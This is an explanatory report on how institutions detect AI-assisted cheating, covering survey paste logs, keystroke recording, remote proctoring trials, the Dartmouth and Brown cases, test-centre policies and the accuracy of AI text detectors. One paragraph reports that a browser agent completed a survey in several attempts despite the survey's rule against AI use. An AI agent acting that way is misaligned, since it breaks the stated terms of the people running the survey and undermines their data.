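Pasting leaves a clearer trace than typing rhythm does. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used pasting to look for AI answers in a paid survey about drones. They recruited 250 people through the websites Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them the page would record what they typed and clicked.

Almost a third of participants copied or pasted something at least once, so a single event was weak evidence of AI use. The researchers flagged participants who had copied a survey question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who had pasted at least once per open-ended question. They also flagged participants who had pasted labels from a chatbot's buttons or menus, or who said they had used AI. In the basic version of the survey, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

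Xu and Malkin acknowledge that the rule can flag someone who drafts answers in another program, and that it misses people who use a model without leaving the expected record of copying and pasting. They had no independent evidence of who had used AI. They had earlier assigned 88 student volunteers at random to use a model or work without one, but the students behaved too differently from people taking surveys online. For example, none of the students browsed other websites during the survey.

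Changing browser tabs was a much weaker signal. A rule based on frequent tab changes agreed with the main rule for 79.9% of participants, but a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 76.9%. The reported figures imply that the tab rule caught about 24 of the 46 suspected AI users and flagged 18 of the other 153 participants.

Asking people not to use AI may have helped. Four of 50 Prolific participants were flagged when the survey didn't ask them to promise to answer without it, and none of 50 were flagged when it did. The difference could be luck. If four of the 100 people were going to use a model whatever the survey said, there would be about a 6% chance that all four ended up in the group that wasn't asked.

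Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but the researchers could no longer use their main rule to measure it. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model. Also, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation. Partly because of such answers, Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled, which also preserves the clearest evidence that someone used a model.

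A February 2026 test covered three browser agents, AI systems that can fill in web forms for a user. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each refused all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30. A clear rule against using AI can therefore stop some AI systems as well as some people.

### Innocent causes of unusual records

Students often create suspicious-looking records for ordinary reasons. Someone who drafts an essay offline and pastes it into the university's system will seem to have written it in a second. A student looking up an unfamiliar word may copy it and switch windows. A programmer may paste in their own earlier code, and someone who dictates may produce whole paragraphs with hardly any keystrokes.

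A lawsuit against Purdue Global Law School, an online school separate from the Argus course, concerns dictation. The school dismissed Nicole Lawtone-Bowles after finding three breaches of academic integrity, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Case spotlights challenges in detecting AI in student work*. An injury makes it hard for her to type for long, and the school had approved her use of speech-to-text software. She says she did not use AI and that the school relied partly on how quickly she produced her work.

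The school's dean, Martin Pritikin, wrote to her that dictation was unlikely to explain nearly perfect essays produced within minutes. Speed alone is weak evidence, because someone speaking at 150 words a minute can dictate a 600-word essay in four minutes. Near-perfect text at that speed is harder to explain, since speech usually needs editing. But she might have prepared the essay before dictating it, so the school would need to know what she did beforehand and how much she corrected afterwards. The school had also raised concerns about her citations, which she blamed on not checking her sources carefully enough. The case was still pending when The Indiana Lawyer reported on it in spring 2026.

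Slow completion times can also be misleading. In the drone survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users must be faster.

Proof that a student pasted a model's answer may not settle whether they broke a rule. De Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education*, surveyed 116 software engineering students about using models in ways the students thought inappropriate. Much of this use happened in programming assignments and routine coursework, often when guidance was unclear. Students more consistently recognised such use as cheating in quizzes and exams.

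### Drafts as a defence

An editing history can help an accused student as well as an investigator. In its guidance on AI text detectors, the University of Kentucky (2026) notes that some people have proposed tracking the writing process as a less harmful alternative. A student who can show how an essay developed over several evenings, including false starts and corrections, has a much better defense than one who can only deny the accusation.

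People can also fake a document's editing history. Mills (2025), in *Why I'm still using AI detection after all, alongside many other strategies*, describes a first-year writing student who offered a document history for work that she judged was clearly not his own. According to *AI Detection and Accountability*, he had used software to fake it. Asking students why they made particular changes would be a useful check, because someone who faked a history may not be able to explain the changes in it.

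A missing draft history is stronger evidence of cheating if teachers told students in advance to keep their drafts. Suppose they did, and 95% of honest students can produce a convincing history but only 20% of cheats can. Failing to produce one would then multiply the odds of guilt by 80/5, or 16. If nobody mentioned drafts until the accusation and only half of the honest students kept them, the multiplier would be just 80/50, or 1.6.

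Requiring these records can also make a teacher's courses less popular. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle (2026) describes asking students for links to their version histories and reviewing how their drafts had developed. More students than ever before dropped his courses in the first week after he explained his AI policy, and his spring evaluations were his lowest since 2019. He couldn't tell whether his enforcement had reduced cheating or led students to hide it better.

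### Recording everyone

An investigator can't reconstruct keystrokes from a finished essay. Thibault and Sorokin (2024) point out in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* that anyone who wants them has to collect them during the writing. So an institution has to record every student to have evidence against the few it later suspects.

A full keystroke log includes sentences the writer deleted. It can also identify the writer. Mehta and colleagues cite research showing that 100 keystrokes, about one long sentence, can be enough to pick a person out of 1,000. Institutions can ask for consent, but a student who needs to pass a course may feel unable to refuse.

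Recording may deter some cheating. Roh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in an introductory programming course, in which students who had to submit keystroke logs felt less tempted to plagiarise and did so slightly less often. Most students viewed the system positively, but some reported anxiety and worries about privacy.

Institutions can make monitoring less intrusive by recording less. Condrey rounds keystroke times to five milliseconds to make them less useful for identifying people. Purdue's server saves a student's code only when they test it, rather than recording keystrokes. These saves are frequent enough to show 30 lines appearing at once.

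## Exams taken at home under remote supervision

Purdue's server records how a student's program develops, but not the room the student is working in. Remote supervision software, also called online proctoring, records both. According to *Examining the Examiners* (2021), it confirms who the candidates are, monitors their behaviour and blocks material they aren't allowed to use. Universities and testing bodies turned to it in 2020, when the pandemic closed exam halls. By the end of 2026, two large testing bodies had sent most of their candidates back to test centres.

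### How the software scores a candidate

In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues tested Proctorio, a widely used system, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The student shows an identity card to the webcam and films the room. The exam then fills the screen, and under the strictest setting the student can't open any other tab or program.

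During the exam, Proctorio records sound, video, typing, pasting and attempts to leave the page. It measures things like head and eye movement, noise, extra faces and absences from the room. The teacher gives each measure a weight, and the software combines them into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, a level up to 35 is low and a level of 60 or more is high. The software also counts "abnormalities", which are differences from the group's average behaviour. Afterwards a teacher can watch the recording, which marks the suspicious moments.

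Eye movements are hard to measure with an ordinary webcam. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026), a study of how people look at pictures, reports a median error of 3.72 degrees for participants' own webcams, compared with 0.76 in a laboratory. On a screen 60 centimetres away, 3.72 degrees is about 4 centimetres. About 16% of the webcam estimates fell outside the picture participants were supposed to be looking at. Exam software may use better methods, but even a perfect method would show only where candidates looked, and many people look away from the screen to think.

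### A test with instructed cheats

In the Twente experiment, 30 computer science students took a mock exam. Six had instructions to cheat using technical methods they chose themselves. Five worked honestly but tried to act nervous, and the other 19 behaved as usual. Staff then reviewed the recordings without knowing who had which role.

| Reviewer | Cheats identified | Honest students suspected |
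|---|---|---|
| Proctorio | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Staff | 1 of 6 | 1 of 24 |

With so few students, these rates are very rough. At 95% confidence, Proctorio's sensitivity could be as high as 46% and its false positive rate as high as 14%.

Proctorio's clean record with honest students is also weak evidence of accuracy, because under the default settings no student, honest or not, scored above 51 or reached the high range. Another Dutch university recommends that staff always review the top fifth of suspicion levels. Only one of the six cheats was in that fifth, and picking a fifth of the students at random would have caught 1.2 cheats on average. Bergmans and colleagues then adjusted the weights, knowing who had cheated, to try to make each cheat stand out, but they still couldn't expose three of the six.

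The staff reviews depended on the software. Reviewers planned to watch a whole recording only if its suspicion level was above 30, and to only spot-check those at 20 or below. They found full recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking through the highlights. The staff were therefore likely to miss any cheater the software had missed.

If the staff's error rates held for 1,000 candidates, 50 of whom cheated, the staff would identify about 8 cheats and suspect about 40 honest candidates. About five in six suspects would be innocent.

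The Twente cheats had more technical skill than most candidates, and they could plan together. Less skilled cheats might be easier to catch, although an earlier informal test at Twente found Proctorio almost useless against low-tech cheating. A Proctorio spokesperson responded to the study by citing three others with larger samples, according to a Motherboard report that downes.ca reproduces.

Records of clicks and window changes can put many more people under suspicion. In *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics*, Akçapınar (2025) analysed 52 students taking a computer-based exam in a supervised room. About a third behaved suspiciously, meaning they selected question text, right-clicked or left the exam page. On average, they scored 30 to 40 points higher than the rest.

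A follow-up, *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026), counted how many of the 25 questions each of 52 students had answered with suspicious behaviour, defined as copying text, right-clicking or leaving the exam page. Twenty-five students were flagged on no questions, and four on one or two, which a stray click could explain. Most of the other 23 were flagged on more than half of the questions. Habitually right-clicking while reading could produce that many flags, but it would not obviously explain the gap of 30 to 40 points in the first study. The scores therefore support the view that the flags reflect cheating in the group as a whole, but neither study established which students had cheated.

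### Honest candidates who look unusual

Software that looks for departures from average behaviour is likely to flag people whose bodies don't behave in the average way. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) is based on interviews with disabled students who had taken such exams. One had received flags for moving out of the camera's view and for stimming (making repetitive movements, as many autistic people do). Using an approved disability accommodation could also trigger flags. Another student said her exam ended midway because she had reached the maximum number of flags.

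Some of the students tried to avoid false flags by staring intently at the screen, sitting up straight or controlling their breathing. One said the supervision brought on a panic attack. Candidates who are managing how they look on camera have less attention for the questions, so the software can lower their scores even if it never flags them.

Neither interviews nor an overall false positive rate can show how often disabled candidates are falsely flagged. If 5% of honest candidates had a condition that gave them a 40% chance of a flag, and everyone else had a 1% chance, the overall false positive rate would be only 3%, but two-thirds of the people falsely flagged would have the condition. The same could happen with skin colour if a system were worse at recognising darker faces. A supplier would have to publish separate rates for each group to show that it had avoided this problem.

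### Supervision as a deterrent

Most of the Twente students thought online supervision would discourage cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compare such supervision to a placebo, which can help because people believe in it.

Exam scores give some support to this idea. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) describes a study of 648 students in two online courses. Average scores fell by 18.6 percentage points in economics and 13.5 in geography after the courses introduced webcam supervision. The paper also cites a review of 49 studies of ability tests, which found a much smaller difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Scores could be lower because people cheat less or because being recorded makes them nervous.

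Teachers who have used online proctoring software are divided on it. In a survey reported in *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), 11 of 26 agreed at least somewhat that the software made cheating less likely, but 14 called it a good solution.

### Access logs at Dartmouth

A log can also mislead when no camera is involved. In January 2021, Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine began investigating whether students had opened course materials during closed-book online exams. The case did not involve AI. The school charged 17 students based on logs from Canvas, the platform that hosted its course pages.

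An access log typically records that a device signed in to a student's account requested a page at a certain time, but not whether the student asked for it. A laptop or phone may automatically refresh a course page left open, and the resulting entry can look like one made by a click. Several technology experts told the student newspaper, The Dartmouth, that Canvas could generate activity when nobody was using it.

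Suppose a student's idle phone contacts the platform once a day at a random time. A two-hour exam then has a 1 in 12 chance of including one of those contacts, and ten such exams have a 58% chance of including at least one. A school that searches the logs of a whole class over many exams will almost certainly find some innocent activity. This is another example of the look-elsewhere effect.

Investigators could look for similar entries at night or during classes, when the student was unlikely to be reading the page. They could also check whether the page was relevant to the exam. According to the digital-rights group EFF, many of the Dartmouth entries were for pages that were not. Even a relevant page is weaker evidence than it seems, because students are most likely to leave open the page they were revising from just before the exam.

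Dartmouth dropped seven cases after some students argued that it had mistaken automatic activity for cheating, according to *Dartmouth dismisses online cheating allegations against med students* in Becker's Hospital Review. In April a committee recommended expelling three of the ten remaining students and giving the other seven lesser penalties, the Sun Journal reported. On 9 June the dean, Duane Compton, dismissed the remaining charges. He cited a further review and new information from the platform's provider, and said the matter would not affect the students' academic records. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that he had apologised to them.

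In March, EFF and the civil-liberties group FIRE had told Dartmouth that Canvas's own documentation warned against using the logs "in isolation" for high-stakes decisions about single users. The dismissals show that a school can come close to expelling students based on data it doesn't understand, though some of the 17 may still have looked at the pages.

Some of the accused said the school had coerced them into confessing. One student, quoted by the newsletter On EdTech, recalled the message as "Here is this infallible data". In the 2012 experiment by Edkins and Dervan, more than half of the innocent students confessed after hearing a similar claim. If students confess because the evidence seems impossible to dispute, their confessions add little to that evidence.

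### The return to test centres

ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, moved its scheduled exams back to test centres in March 2026, except in countries where it has no centre. It had stopped selling most remote versions of its on-demand exams in November 2025. It cited concerns about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves". Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that safeguards could no longer keep up with cheating methods, particularly those using AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*.

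The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) also moved the multiple-choice part of its law school entrance test, the LSAT, to in-person testing in August 2026. Krinsky's announcement, *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, cites security and the technical problems that stop some remote candidates from finishing. It does not list AI as a reason. The ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to services in mainland China that helped people cheat on the remote test.

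Remote candidates made up about 40% of LSAT takers but most of the score holds, where LSAC delays a result for security reasons. They were therefore at least one and a half times as likely as in-person candidates to have a score held. This may reflect more cheating at home, but a hold isn't a finding of guilt, and remote supervision may produce more false alarms.

Both bodies allow exceptions, but on different terms:

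| Candidate | ACCA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Support in a test centre | Remote if a centre can't suitably provide the accommodation |
| Far from a centre | Remote only if the country has no centre | Remote if over 180 miles or three hours' drive away, in the US and Canada |
| Other exceptions | One sustainability diploma, in every country | Military personnel and families abroad; some centre closures |

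The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) lists medical need as another ground for taking an ACCA exam remotely, but ACCA's own guidance does not. A typical reason to take the LSAT remotely is the need for a human reader, because reading aloud would disturb others in a test centre.

For some candidates the change means a long journey. ACCA students complained that there was one centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon and Cornwall, and one student had a 280-mile round trip, according to PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*. According to LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), 93% of people who took the November 2025 test in the US and Canada lived within an hour of a centre, and 99.7% lived within three hours. The remaining 0.3% may qualify for a remote test because of the distance, but nearly 7% live one to three hours away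 and generally do not qualify. The distance exception doesn't cover other countries, where journeys may be longer.

The LSAT's new rules will probably also make disabled people a much larger share of remote test-takers. They may be especially likely to trigger false flags, so it matters how LSAC handles a flag. LSAC promises a live human supervisor for every remote candidate, according to Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. A person who knows about a candidate's condition can interpret an unusual movement better than software that counts flags.

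The main argument for home testing is that it gives access to people who can't easily reach a test centre. According to GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?*, GMAC, which runs the GMAT business school test, introduced its online exam in 2020 partly for disabled people and those living far from centres. ACCA still gives access as its reason for offering remote exams in countries without a centre.

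Some universities are also cutting back on unsupervised exams. Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to put supervisors in every exam room, ending a 133-year tradition of unsupervised exams (Gioino, 2026, *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*). The number of take-home finals scheduled there had already fallen from 168 to 49 in a year, according to Topaz and Bahl.

### Confessions at Brown

In March 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave his welfare economics class a take-home midterm. A shooting on campus in December had left some students afraid to sit in a classroom. The exam was closed-book, but nobody supervised it, even remotely. Students had an eleven-hour window for a test designed to take two hours, and were trusted not to use outside help.

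The 86 students averaged 96 out of 100. Earlier midterms, which Serrano considered easier, had averages of 65 to 80. His graders gave ChatGPT the questions and got an oddly convoluted proof that also appeared in dozens of the students' papers. The Brown Daily Herald (2026) reported that Serrano also found signs of collaboration.

Serrano announced that the final would be in person, and that the midterm would count only if students' marks on the two exams roughly matched. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine skipped the final. About 22 of those 27 had perfect midterm scores. The 59 who took the final averaged 48.8, and Serrano voided the midterm.

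Topaz and Bahl tested whether anxiety, a harder final or similar factors could explain the results. Such factors would lower most students' marks but leave the better students near the top, giving a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 between the two exams. The actual correlation was 0.06. In simulated classes without cheating, the pattern almost never appeared unless the two exams measured largely unrelated abilities. The scores can't show whether students used AI or copied from each other, or what any one student did.

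Serrano then encouraged students to confess, and 53 admitted using AI tools, according to The Korea Daily's *AI cheating* (2026). The newspaper's figure of 62% is their share of the 86 students enrolled at the time of the midterm. The share of cheaters who confessed is unknown. Because the midterm was void, students who confessed would not get a zero for it. Serrano also gave the final more weight and required an essay on the role of university education.

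Whether such an offer tempts innocent students depends on what they would gain by confessing. In the 2012 experiment, innocent students who confessed avoided a hearing they expected to lose and the heavier penalty that would follow. At Brown, the midterm no longer counted for anyone, so confessing could not save an innocent student's mark. But an honest student whose answer looked suspicious might still confess to avoid a possible misconduct case. The university had no standard method for judging AI cases, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Guilty or not guilty* (2025), so the student would have had trouble predicting the outcome.

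The number of cheaters implied by the 53 confessions depends heavily on how many innocent students confessed. The table assumes that 89.2% of the guilty students confessed, as in the 2012 experiment. Its last row also uses that experiment's confession rate for innocent students.

| Innocent students who confess | Implied cheats among 86 students | Innocent people among the 53 confessions |
|---|---|---|
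| 0% | 59 | 0 |
| 10% | 56 | 3 |
| 30% | 46 | 12 |
| 56.4% | 14 | 41 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the same strange proof appearing in dozens of papers, and Brown's innocent students had less reason to confess than those in the experiment. A low rate of false confessions is therefore more likely. Even at a rate of 10%, about three of the 53 would be innocent, and the total would not identify them.

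Serrano had publicly estimated that at least 50 students cheated. The confessions support that estimate only if he made it before he counted them.

He also recommends looking for students whose scores on two exams differ by 20 points or more. In his own class, the average student who took both exams dropped 47 points, so this rule would have flagged an honest student who found the final as hard as everyone else did. A more useful check would be to ask students who confess for their chatbot conversation, which an innocent student would not have.

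## AI text detectors and the Adelphi University case

Brown's graders grew suspicious because they had seen ChatGPT produce the same odd proof. Most essays contain nothing that distinctive, so many universities have turned to AI text detectors. One of the most widely used comes from Turnitin, which also sells plagiarism-checking software. In January 2026 a New York judge threw out a cheating finding that began with a Turnitin score of 100%.

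### How detectors work

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one. Many detectors use the same probabilities to examine a finished text. They run it through a model and measure how well the model would have predicted each word. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

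Here *N* is the number of words and *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigned to the *i*th word, given the words before it. If every word had a 1 in 10 chance, the perplexity is 10, and if every word had a 1 in 50 chance, it is 50. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly generate likely words. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", which is how much the perplexity varies across a text.

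Other detectors are trained classifiers. Their makers collect many texts written by people and by models, and train a neural network to tell them apart. The network can learn any difference between the two collections, including one unrelated to AI, such as a difference in subject or formality. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers.

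Unlike a plagiarism checker, an AI text detector has no copied passage to show a teacher, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so neither the teacher nor the student can check its result against a source.

### What "76% AI" means

A detector's percentage can measure several things, including the share of sentences that look AI-written, a rank within a reference collection, or a raw model score rescaled to run from 0 to 100 (Schnell, 2026, *Who Wrote This?*). It is usually not the chance that the student cheated. Turnitin's percentage estimates how much of the text is AI-written, so a score of 76% means that the software classifies about three-quarters of the text as AI-written.

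Even if a detector's percentage is an accurate probability in testing, it may not be accurate where AI use is more or less common. Suppose a company tests its detector on a collection that is half human and half AI, and 76% of the texts that score "76%" are AI-written, which is odds of about 3.2 to 1. In a class where only one essay in ten is AI-written, the same score would give odds of about 0.35 to 1, or a 26% chance.

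A high score is also weaker evidence of AI use than the number of flagged sentences makes it seem. Turnitin has reported a false positive rate below 4% for single sentences and below 1% for whole documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). If sentence errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 4%, only about one in 40,000 honest 50-sentence essays would have ten or more sentences flagged. But all 50 sentences share one writer's style, and if that style misleads the software in one sentence, it will probably do so in many others.

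A 1% false positive rate for documents can produce hundreds of wrongful flags when a university checks everything its students hand in. Vanderbilt University submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. If none were AI-written, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag 750. If a tenth were AI-written, it would wrongly flag 675. Vanderbilt turned the AI detector off in 2023, partly because of this calculation.

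If the errors were independent, a student who honestly wrote 40 papers during a degree would have a 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. But the errors would probably recur for the same few students, as with typing detectors.

### Recent accuracy tests

The best commercial detectors now do well on text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had four language models write matching passages. Pangram almost never misclassified human or AI text on medium and long passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most about 1% of longer human texts, according to The Decoder, but did worse on very short ones.

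An open-source detector called RoBERTa, trained on the output of a 2019 model, had an AUC between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the type of text and the model that wrote it. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate human passages as more suspicious than AI ones. A university that picks a free detector may therefore get far worse results than those published for the market leaders.

For some comparisons, Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same passages on which they then measured its errors, so users should expect slightly worse results than those reported. They also did not test Turnitin or use any student essays.

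Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 at their default settings. The human writing consisted of 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, simple prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |

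A detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence, if the passages were independent. But each author supplied five passages. If a detector tends to get all of an author's passages right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 99, and the rate could be as high as 3%. Originality.ai's false positive rate was 10% on published fiction, which accounted for 16 of its 19 errors, and about 1% on everything else.

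In a harder test, with AI passages less typical of a model's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. Passing a detector is therefore fairly weak evidence that a writer didn't use AI.

Student work often mixes human and AI writing, and detectors are less reliable on such text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as AI use raised Pangram's false positive rate a lot but GPTZero's only a little. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers both counted "mixed" and accepted less confident results. The rates were higher still per applicant, because each applicant had submitted several essays.

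A university that treats a "mixed" result as a finding of AI use may therefore be using a much less reliable test than the one that produced the strong published results. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) also cites evidence that detectors do poorly on short segments, on texts that alternate between human and AI writing, and on AI sentences that a person has edited.

These results also go out of date quickly. The University of Kentucky warns that detectors' accuracy changes as companies release and update language models, often within a single semester.

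### Writers using a second language

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. They were nearly perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, according to Liang's later account in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

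(All seven detectors agreed in flagging 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89 of them, or 98%. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* attributes the 98% to a single detector, which makes that detector look much worse than it was.)

Perplexity seems to explain much of the gap. People writing in a second language often use common words and familiar constructions, which a model predicts easily. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%. Simplifying the words in the American essays raised their false positive rate.

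The 61.3% figure describes detectors from early 2023, and later findings range from no disadvantage for non-native writers to a larger one. Schnell contrasts it with a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and reported near-perfect accuracy with no disadvantage for non-native writers. Turnitin reported that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

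The largest recent test used academic manuscripts. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers from an English editing service. They tested the original version of each document and a version revised by a professional editor. One of the three researchers works for the company that runs the service. The table gives the false positive rates of six detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022.

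| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The content and the author stayed the same, so the changes in the last column come from the editing. The same edits made MAGE less likely to flag the text and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to. Someone who pays an editor or gets help from a university writing centre can be more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector the university uses.

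The differences between detectors are much larger than the effect of editing. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, flagged almost none of the documents, so false positives on second-language writing are avoidable. But a low false positive rate alone does not show that a detector can identify AI text, since a detector that never flagged anything would have a rate of 0%.

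A rate of 100% may also reflect a badly placed threshold more than a useless signal. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) illustrates the difference with tests on Kazakh text. One ready-made classifier flagged 81.4% of human passages and had an AUC of 0.29, so no threshold would have made it accurate. When the researchers used human-written Kazakh texts to set the thresholds of perplexity-style detectors, false positive rates were between 0.6% and 1.4% on new human texts, but the detectors missed much of the AI writing.

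### A limit on every detector

Better engineering can improve a detector only as far as human and AI texts differ. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, expressed this limit using total variation distance, or TV. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a person writes a text in the set and the chance that a model does. It is 0 if people and models write every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

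The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its sensitivity can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 1%, the detector can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Applying the same rule at every possible threshold gives a ceiling on the AUC:

$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

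The formula is correct for any two sources of text, but it doesn't give the value of TV in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to fall as models improve. They found that text from larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, was closer to human text than text from smaller versions. To make the estimate possible, they had to sort all words and word fragments into five groups and compare only the sequences of groups, which discards most of the information a detector would use.

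More recent tests give a better idea of TV for the texts they cover. In Epoch AI's simple-prompt test, Pangram caught every AI passage and flagged no human ones, so TV must have been close to 1 for those passages, allowing for chance. Companies also train their models to be helpful and agreeable, not to reproduce the full variety of human writing, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to detect.

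### Longer texts and repeated samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text can be small for one passage but larger for many. If a phrase appears in 60% of AI passages and 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them, the TV for one passage is 0.2. With 25 independent passages from the same source, a detector can count how many contain the phrase, and the TV rises to 0.69. With 101 passages it is 0.96, which raises the ceiling on the AUC from 0.68 for one passage to above 0.99.

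In general, the number of passages a detector needs grows with 1/TV², so if the TV for a single passage is halved, the detector needs about four times as many passages. This helps someone investigating a social media account with thousands of posts. A teacher usually has only one essay, and its paragraphs share a topic, a plan and a writer, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent passages.

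Checking more essays by the same student can make a mistake worse. If an honest student naturally uses the telltale phrase in 60% of passages, a detector that compares the student with the average person will assign a higher and higher probability to AI use as it checks more essays. Comparing the new essay with work the student wrote under supervision avoids this.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, builds a stronger argument against detectors on this variety among students. Suppose that a share π of students write in a way that lies within a distance δ of AI text. By the same rule as before, a detector that catches a share β of AI texts must flag each of those students at a rate of at least β − δ. The average false positive rate for all students is then at least

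$$\pi(\beta - \delta)$$

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI text and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%, or at least 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest essays. If a university caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the same detector can catch no more than 6% of AI essays.

The algebra is right, but the numbers are illustrations, as Garland says. He argues that they are plausible because the detectors in the 2023 study flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays. But a high false positive rate doesn't show that the two kinds of text overlap, because a bad detector can flag essays that a good one would easily classify as human.

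By the same formula, if a tenth of the writers in Epoch AI's test had been within 0.05 of AI text, a detector that caught nearly all the AI passages should have flagged at least 9% of the human ones, or about 47 of the 495. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. No one has measured the overlap with AI text in a first-year class, but it could be larger there, especially for a task like summarising an article in 500 words, because students vary more in ability than published authors and may write less distinctively.

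### The Adelphi case

Orion Newby enrolled at Adelphi University, a private university in Garden City, New York, in August 2024. He is autistic and took part in Bridges, the university's support programme for students with autism and related conditions. On 7 November he submitted an essay on Christianity and Islam for a world civilisation course, after getting help from a Bridges tutor. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero ten days later.

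The two met on 20 November. Oelze reported to the university that day that Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%, and that Newby had said he used Grammarly but that AI had not written the essay. Grammarly can generate text as well as correct grammar, so his use of it doesn't show which kind of help he had. In his lawsuit, Newby says he denied using its generative features. Adelphi had also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, according to Newsday.

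Newby objected in writing the same day. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and both had put the chance of AI writing at 0%. On 3 December the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified him that he was responsible for a violation. He had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or be unable to register for classes. His parents learned that a second offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

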